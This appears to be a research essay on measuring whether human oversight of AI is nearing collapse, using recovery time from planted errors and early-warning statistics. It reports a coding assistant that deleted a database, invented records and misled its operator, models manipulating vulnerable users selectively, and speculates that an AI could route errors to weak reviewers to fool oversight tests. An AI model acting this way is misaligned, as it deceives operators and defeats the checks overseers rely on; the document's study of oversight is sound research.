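A company could plant a burst of errors to measure how fast its reviewers recover. But it would not know whether slower recovery means that oversight is about to fail, because nobody has compared recovery in teams that later failed with recovery in teams that did not. For now, the case for the warning rests on analogy with other systems where researchers have looked for it.

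| System | Threshold known? | Slow change? | Direct measurement? | Replicates? | Useful prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast cultures | Yes | Yes | Yes | At least 46 | Signals rose, but nobody compared them with cell counts |
| Cleared seagrass | No | Two fixed levels of stress | Yes | One site per level | Not tested |
| Fertilised Michigan lakes | Partly | Yes | Yes, from chlorophyll | One or two reference lakes | Weeks of notice in some trials |
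| Routine lake records | No | Often not | Sparse samples | Few | Little better than guessing |
| Honeybee colonies | Only in models | Often not | No, hive temperature | Ten hives | None shown |
| Atlantic circulation | Disputed | Doubtful | No, mostly sea temperature | None | Unknown |
| Share prices | No | Often not | Doubtful | Several crashes | Not from slowing |
| Damaged drones | Roughly | In most tests | Yes, from rotor speeds | Many flights | Detected failures, but timed them poorly |
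| Human oversight of AI | Only in models | Often not | Not yet | Many teams | Not tested |

The best results come from experiments in which researchers deliberately stressed yeast, lakes and drones, knowing roughly what would happen. Human oversight looks more like the honeybee case. In both, the threshold exists only in models and the usual measurements are indirect, but there are many similar units to compare. Oversight also has advantages over a hive, because a company can safely disturb its teams on a small scale and decide how quickly to give them more AI work.

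### What people watch for now

Nobody appears to have proposed using the time people take to correct AI errors as a sign that oversight is nearing a threshold. The idea is an inference from other fields. In the closest published suggestion, Park and colleagues recommend looking for critical slowing down in measures of human skill as AI improves. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) considers how small AI-driven disruptions could accumulate until society collapses. She lists as an open question which early signs would show that corrective feedback can no longer contain these disruptions. Van Beers and colleagues suggest extending their work on drones to reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, but do not mention human reviewers.

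Published lists of warning signs mostly describe what AI systems do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses a method that intelligence agencies developed to anticipate attacks. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift in behaviour. None of them measures how long errors take to correct. The report's warning scale runs from 0 to 5 and mentions corrective measures only at level 5, when they are already "ineffective", which is too late for an early warning.

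This gap is strange, because Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control currently looks like a gradual erosion of human oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to filling it. Its 12 observable traces of AI systems escaping control, such as unexpected network connections, don't include correction time either, but the paper also finds that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful. It says that detecting this means monitoring how people respond to the agent, which no existing technical framework does.

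Two other frameworks measure recovery, but neither uses a change in its speed to predict failure. One measure in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) is the share of multi-step tasks in which an AI agent recovers from its own mistakes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the speed of restoration as one way to judge the response after an incident.

Some systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point. The argument by analogy is that human oversight of AI is such a system, so slower error correction should warn that oversight is about to fail. The argument needs six premises.

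### Premise 1: oversight has a normal state to which it returns

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as monitoring for signs of a problem and then intervening. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds a decision between these steps and calls the three steps a control loop. Such a loop can keep errors near their usual level, because when more errors arrive, reviewers find more of them and the excess shrinks.

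There is some evidence on how people recover when AI advice gets worse. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stress test that divides a person's performance after the decline in advice by their performance before it. A person has recovered once their performance returns to a chosen share of its earlier level, such as 90%, and stays there. Liu applied the framework to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In the chess study, where the quality of the advice dropped partway through, performance fell sharply and then only partly recovered.

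This does not show that people lack a normal state. They had only ten trials after the change, and the advice stayed bad. Someone who settles at a lower level under worse advice may have reached a new equilibrium instead of failing to return to the old one. To measure recovery, an experimenter would have to make the advice worse for a while and then restore it.

A more basic objection is that oversight may be too broad to have one normal state. Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in degrees and exists at different levels. A team might lose track of individual code changes and still control what the company releases.

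The premise is more plausible for something narrow, such as the backlog of uncorrected errors in one team's invoices over a few months. A manager could test it by checking whether the backlog returns to about the same size after both busy and quiet weeks. If the backlog wanders without returning, as share prices may, there is no recovery time to measure.

### Premise 2: the measurement tracks recovery of the whole system

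Testing recovery directly has a good theoretical basis. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) treats return time, which is how long a system takes to recover from a disturbance, as a more fundamental measure of stability than autocorrelation, because it doesn't depend on how often someone takes readings. But most companies record only how long individual items wait, and those waits can stay short while the team as a whole recovers more slowly.

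Even a measure of recovery can mislead. Suppose people regain lost performance exponentially, with a time constant of 10 days. After a fall to 60% of the baseline, they take about 14 days to get back to 90%. After a fall to 85%, they take about 4 days. A manager who compared those two results would think that recovery had slowed more than threefold, when only the size of the disturbance had changed. Repeated tests therefore need disturbances of the same size, or an estimate of the recovery rate.

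Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, describe a harder problem. In a system with many variables, only one combination of them may slow down near a fold, while the rest keep fluctuating as usual. An observer who measures a mixture sees

variance of the mixture = A/√μ + B

where μ is the distance to the fold, A sets the contribution of the part that is losing stability, and B is the constant contribution of everything else. As μ approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, so the signal does eventually appear. If B is large, it appears very late.

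For example, suppose that at the start the unstable part contributes 1 unit of variance and everything else contributes 10:

| Distance left to the fold | Recovery time of the unstable part | Variance of the unstable part | Variance of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 44% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 4% | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2.4% | 6.5 | 6.5 | 16.5 |

An alarm set to go off when variance has risen by 50% would sound with 44% of the distance to the tipping point left if it measured only the unstable part, but with 2.4% left if it measured the mixture. By then the crest that keeps the system in its valley would have sunk to about 0.4% of its original height, so random fluctuations would probably have tipped the system already. With 4% of the distance left, an observer who mistook the mixture for the unstable part would see that variance had risen from 11 to 15 and wrongly conclude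 that 54% was left.

Review records could easily be such a mixture. How long a document waits depends on holidays, deadlines and its length, and perhaps only slightly on unnoticed errors. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the lack of a clear signal is no evidence that a system is far from a threshold, so normal correction times should not reassure a manager.

Warning signs may also be missing when one team's failure overloads another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* includes cases in which one system shows warning signs before it tips, but a second system, which the first then tips, shows none. If the people who check AI-written code stop coping, the people who handle customer complaints may suddenly receive far more faults, without their own work having slowed first.

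Planting a large burst of errors partly solves this problem. It adds a known number of errors to the backlog, so their decline should be distinguishable from the effects of holidays and deadlines. But the tester must also count how much correct work reviewers reject, because a team could appear to recover quickly by rejecting nearly everything. Liu found a similar tradeoff in a study of judgements about art, where people who were better at resisting misleading AI advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

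### Premise 3: self-reinforcing feedback creates a threshold

People usually describe declining oversight as a vicious circle. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years instead of writing them. Checking contracts takes expertise that comes from drafting them, so each round of delegation weakens later oversight. In models of imitation and lost skill, circles like this produce tipping points.

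A vicious circle does not always continue until nothing is left, though. Suppose people lose 10% of their checking ability, and each loss leads to another half as large. The losses of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to only 20%. A threshold exists only if, at some point, each loss causes another at least as large. Nobody has measured how strong this feedback is in people who check AI.

Other feedbacks work in the opposite direction. An embarrassing mistake makes people check more carefully, and an outage forces them to practise. When Park and colleagues simulated people using a highly capable AI, the people's skill ended at 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the AI never failed, and at 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time.

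Even without a tipping point, slower correction can make catastrophe more likely. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) models an AI system as moving between normal, degraded and catastrophic states, at rates that include how fast people or safeguards detect problems and recover from them. In a minimal version of such a model, a degraded system becomes catastrophic at a rate f and returns to normal at a rate r, so the chance that it becomes catastrophic before it recovers is f/(f + r). If f is 0.01 a day, cutting r from 0.5 to 0.25 a day nearly doubles that chance, from 2.0% to 3.8%.

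Slower correction is therefore a reason for concern whether or not oversight has a threshold. But without one, the slowdown is an ordinary decline in performance, and a manager has no reason to expect a sudden collapse.

### Premise 4: conditions change gradually

Some pressures on reviewers build up slowly. Skills fade over months, and staff leave one at a time. The experts whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consulted stressed that loss of control may also emerge gradually, as AI systems gain influence in subtle ways.

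However, AI capability rises in jumps as new models are released. Park and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took AI across their capability threshold. In their equations, the recovery time of delegation would go from about 5 steps to about 14 with no values in between, so there would be no trend to notice.

The amount of work can also jump. For example, if a company gives all its staff an AI system that drafts reports, its reviewers might suddenly have twice as many reports to check.

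A doubling like that could push a review team past a fold. In the backlog model where errors lead to more errors, a team that receives 50 new errors a day recovers in about 3 days. If new errors suddenly double to 100 a day, then after about 11 days the backlog is too large for the team to recover, even if new errors fall back to 50 a day. A monthly test could show a healthy recovery time, and the backlog could pass that point before the next test.

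Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, simulated a harvested population and raised the harvest at different speeds until the population collapsed. Autocorrelation rose significantly in 60% of runs at the fastest increase, and in all runs when the harvest rose one-eighth as fast. Faster change leaves fewer readings before the collapse, but it made the warning signals harder to detect even when the number of readings was the same.

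Even the fastest simulated increase in harvest was slow compared with changes in AI. The harvest rose from 1.6 to 2.8 over 500 time steps. If the model has the same parameter values as the pasture model, about 250 recovery times passed before the population reached the fold. For a review team that recovers in 3 days, that would be about two years, and new AI models come out much more often than that.

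Warning signals are also harder to detect in systems that respond slowly. When van der Bolt and colleagues made the population respond at one-fifth of its normal speed, they detected the signals in only about 40% of runs, compared with about 95% at normal speed. If the random disturbances stayed at full strength, the slower populations also tended to collapse earlier, while still some distance from the fold. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe a "race against the clock", because the average wait for a chance collapse gets shorter as the threshold approaches, while an observer needs more time to measure the slowing.

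Very gradual change is therefore also dangerous, because the team spends longer near its threshold, where random events can tip it. If such a team has a 1% chance of tipping each week, it has about a 4% chance of tipping within four weeks and about a 41% chance within a year.

Companies can make this premise more accurate by introducing AI work in stages. Suppose the team in the backlog model receives a little more work at each stage and waits for the backlog to settle before testing its recovery:

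| New errors a day | Recovery time (days) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 |
| 54 | 4.2 |
| 58 | 6.4 |

Applying Wissel's extrapolation to the last two rows puts the fold at about 61 errors a day. This is below the true value of 64, so in this case the estimate is on the safe side. Real measurements would be much noisier, but a manager would at least see recovery slowing before deciding on the next stage.

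A late warning may also be better than none. Van der Bolt and colleagues point out that when a system responds slowly, people can still have time to reverse the change after it crosses its threshold, which they call catching it in free fall. The review team had months to do that when it was just past its fold, but 11 days after errors suddenly doubled.

### Premise 5: the disturbances keep the same character

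Recovery times are comparable only if the disturbances are similar. Testers can keep planted errors similar because they choose them, but real AI errors change with every model. Suppose reviewers take 1 day to correct an easy error and 10 days to correct a hard one. If 10% of errors are hard, the average is 1.9 days. If a new model makes fewer errors but 30% of them are hard, the average nearly doubles to 3.7 days, although the reviewers are as good as before and may have less to do.

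An AI system can also affect how long correction takes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and filled it with more than 4,000 invented user records. It then delayed recovery by wrongly telling the operator that nobody could restore the data. In such a case, a long correction time is better evidence about the AI than about the people overseeing it.

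An AI system that gains from unnoticed errors might adapt its disturbances to the person taking the measurements, which yeast and algae did not do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which language models learned to identify vulnerable users and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Something similar could happen with reviewers. Suppose most reviewers miss 10% of errors, but one in twenty misses 60%. If errors are spread evenly among the reviewers, the team misses 12.5% of them. If half of the errors go to the weak reviewers, the team misses 35%. A test that spread planted errors evenly across the team would still measure 12.5%, so it would not show that oversight had become much worse.

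Randomly assigning reviewers would help, provided the AI system cannot find out who will check its work. Testers could also plant two sets of errors, keeping one the same to track the reviewers and regularly updating the other from the AI's recent mistakes. If correction slowed only for the updated set, the errors would probably have become harder to correct, whereas if it slowed for both, the reviewers would be the more likely cause. The updated set would not include errors that the AI had hidden from everyone, since nobody would know to add them.

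Reviewers may change their behaviour too, as traders do when they react to a forecast. If reviewers know that their manager watches recovery time, they have a reason to shorten it, for example by dealing first with errors they suspect are tests.

### Premise 6: the signal adds something to simpler measures

Simple measures can miss important changes, as latency does in the backlog model. Liu gives another example, from a study of logical reasoning. A tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but did not change how well they performed when the AI's advice was unreliable. A company that tracked only how accurately people judged themselves would have thought they had become more resilient.

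*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. But to reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review about a third more of one system's work than of the other's (39.2% versus 29.6%). The paper also lists the delay in detecting errors as a useful measurement when records are too incomplete to trace what went wrong.

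These examples support looking beyond accuracy, but not necessarily measuring recovery. A simple measure, the share of work that needs review, revealed the difference between the two AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also notes that oversight capacity depends on reviewers' workload, which is much easier to measure than recovery time. In the beehives, mean temperature did at least as well as slowing indicators, and in the imitation model, the share of unchecked work gave nearly the same warning as recovery time.

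A company or regulator could test whether slower recovery warns of failing oversight by tracking many teams and seeing which ones fail. It would record each team's recovery time, workload, share of work checked and share of planted errors found, then check whether recovery time improves predictions based on the other three measures. Everyone would need to agree in advance on what counts as failure, such as missing more than half of serious errors for a month. If 5% of teams fail each year, observing 50 failures would take 1,000 teams for one year or 200 teams for five years.

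Until then, managers have less reason to track recovery time than workload or the share of work checked. It takes more effort to measure, and nobody has shown that it predicts failure better.

### What an alarm would be worth

Even if all six premises hold, most alarms could be false, because most teams are not about to fail. Suppose 5% of teams are near failure, and the signal raises an alarm for 70% of those teams and for 30% of the others. Among 1,000 teams, the results would be:

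| | Near failure | Not near failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| No alarm | 15 | 665 | 680 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 alarms, or about 11%, are correct. An alarm therefore raises the estimated probability of failure from 5% to about 11%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2%.

The 70% and 30% are invented for the example and may be too optimistic. In the nine-lake study, the best combined signal using monthly data detected 62% of coming shifts and raised a false alarm in 51% of the other cases. At those rates, only 6% of alarms would be correct, barely more than the 5% a manager would get by picking teams at random.

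More frequent testing produces more false alarms. If a healthy team takes the test every month, and each test has a 30% chance of a false alarm, the team can expect three or four false alarms a year. Waiting for two alarms in a row would help, since about 22% of double alarms would be correct if the errors were independent. But a healthy team with unusually difficult work would probably set off the alarm every time, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

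Whether to act on an alarm that signals an 11% chance of failure depends on the cost of the response. Suppose the response prevents half of failures. After an alarm, it is worthwhile if a failure would cost more than about 18 times as much as the response. Without an alarm, failure is less likely, so it would have to cost about 91 times as much. The alarm therefore changes the decision only when the cost of a failure is between about 18 and 91 times that of the response. Replacing the team or withdrawing the AI probably costs too much even after an alarm, while a precaution that costs less than about 1/91 as much as a failure is worth taking in every team all the time.

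An alarm that indicates an 11% chance that a team is near failure could justify a second look at work the team has already approved. Someone from another team could recheck 50 approved items chosen at random, which might take a day or two. Suppose 2% of approved items contain an error in a healthy team and 10% do in a team near failure. The recheck would then find three or more errors in about 8% of healthy teams and 89% of teams near failure. Finding that many errors after an alarm would raise the probability that the team is near failure from 11% to about 58%.

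That would be enough to justify slowing the flow of AI work for a week, lending the team another reviewer, or holding back the riskiest output until someone has checked it again. Each of these would do some good even if the team turned out to be busy but still reviewing well.

The recheck would also work without the alarm, so a company that can recheck every team has little use for the alarm. If the company rechecked 50 items in every team, about 37% of the teams with three or more errors would really be near failure, compared with 11% of the teams flagged by the alarm alone. Using the alarm first would reduce the number of teams to recheck from 1,000 to 320, but the company would then miss 15 of the 50 teams near failure.
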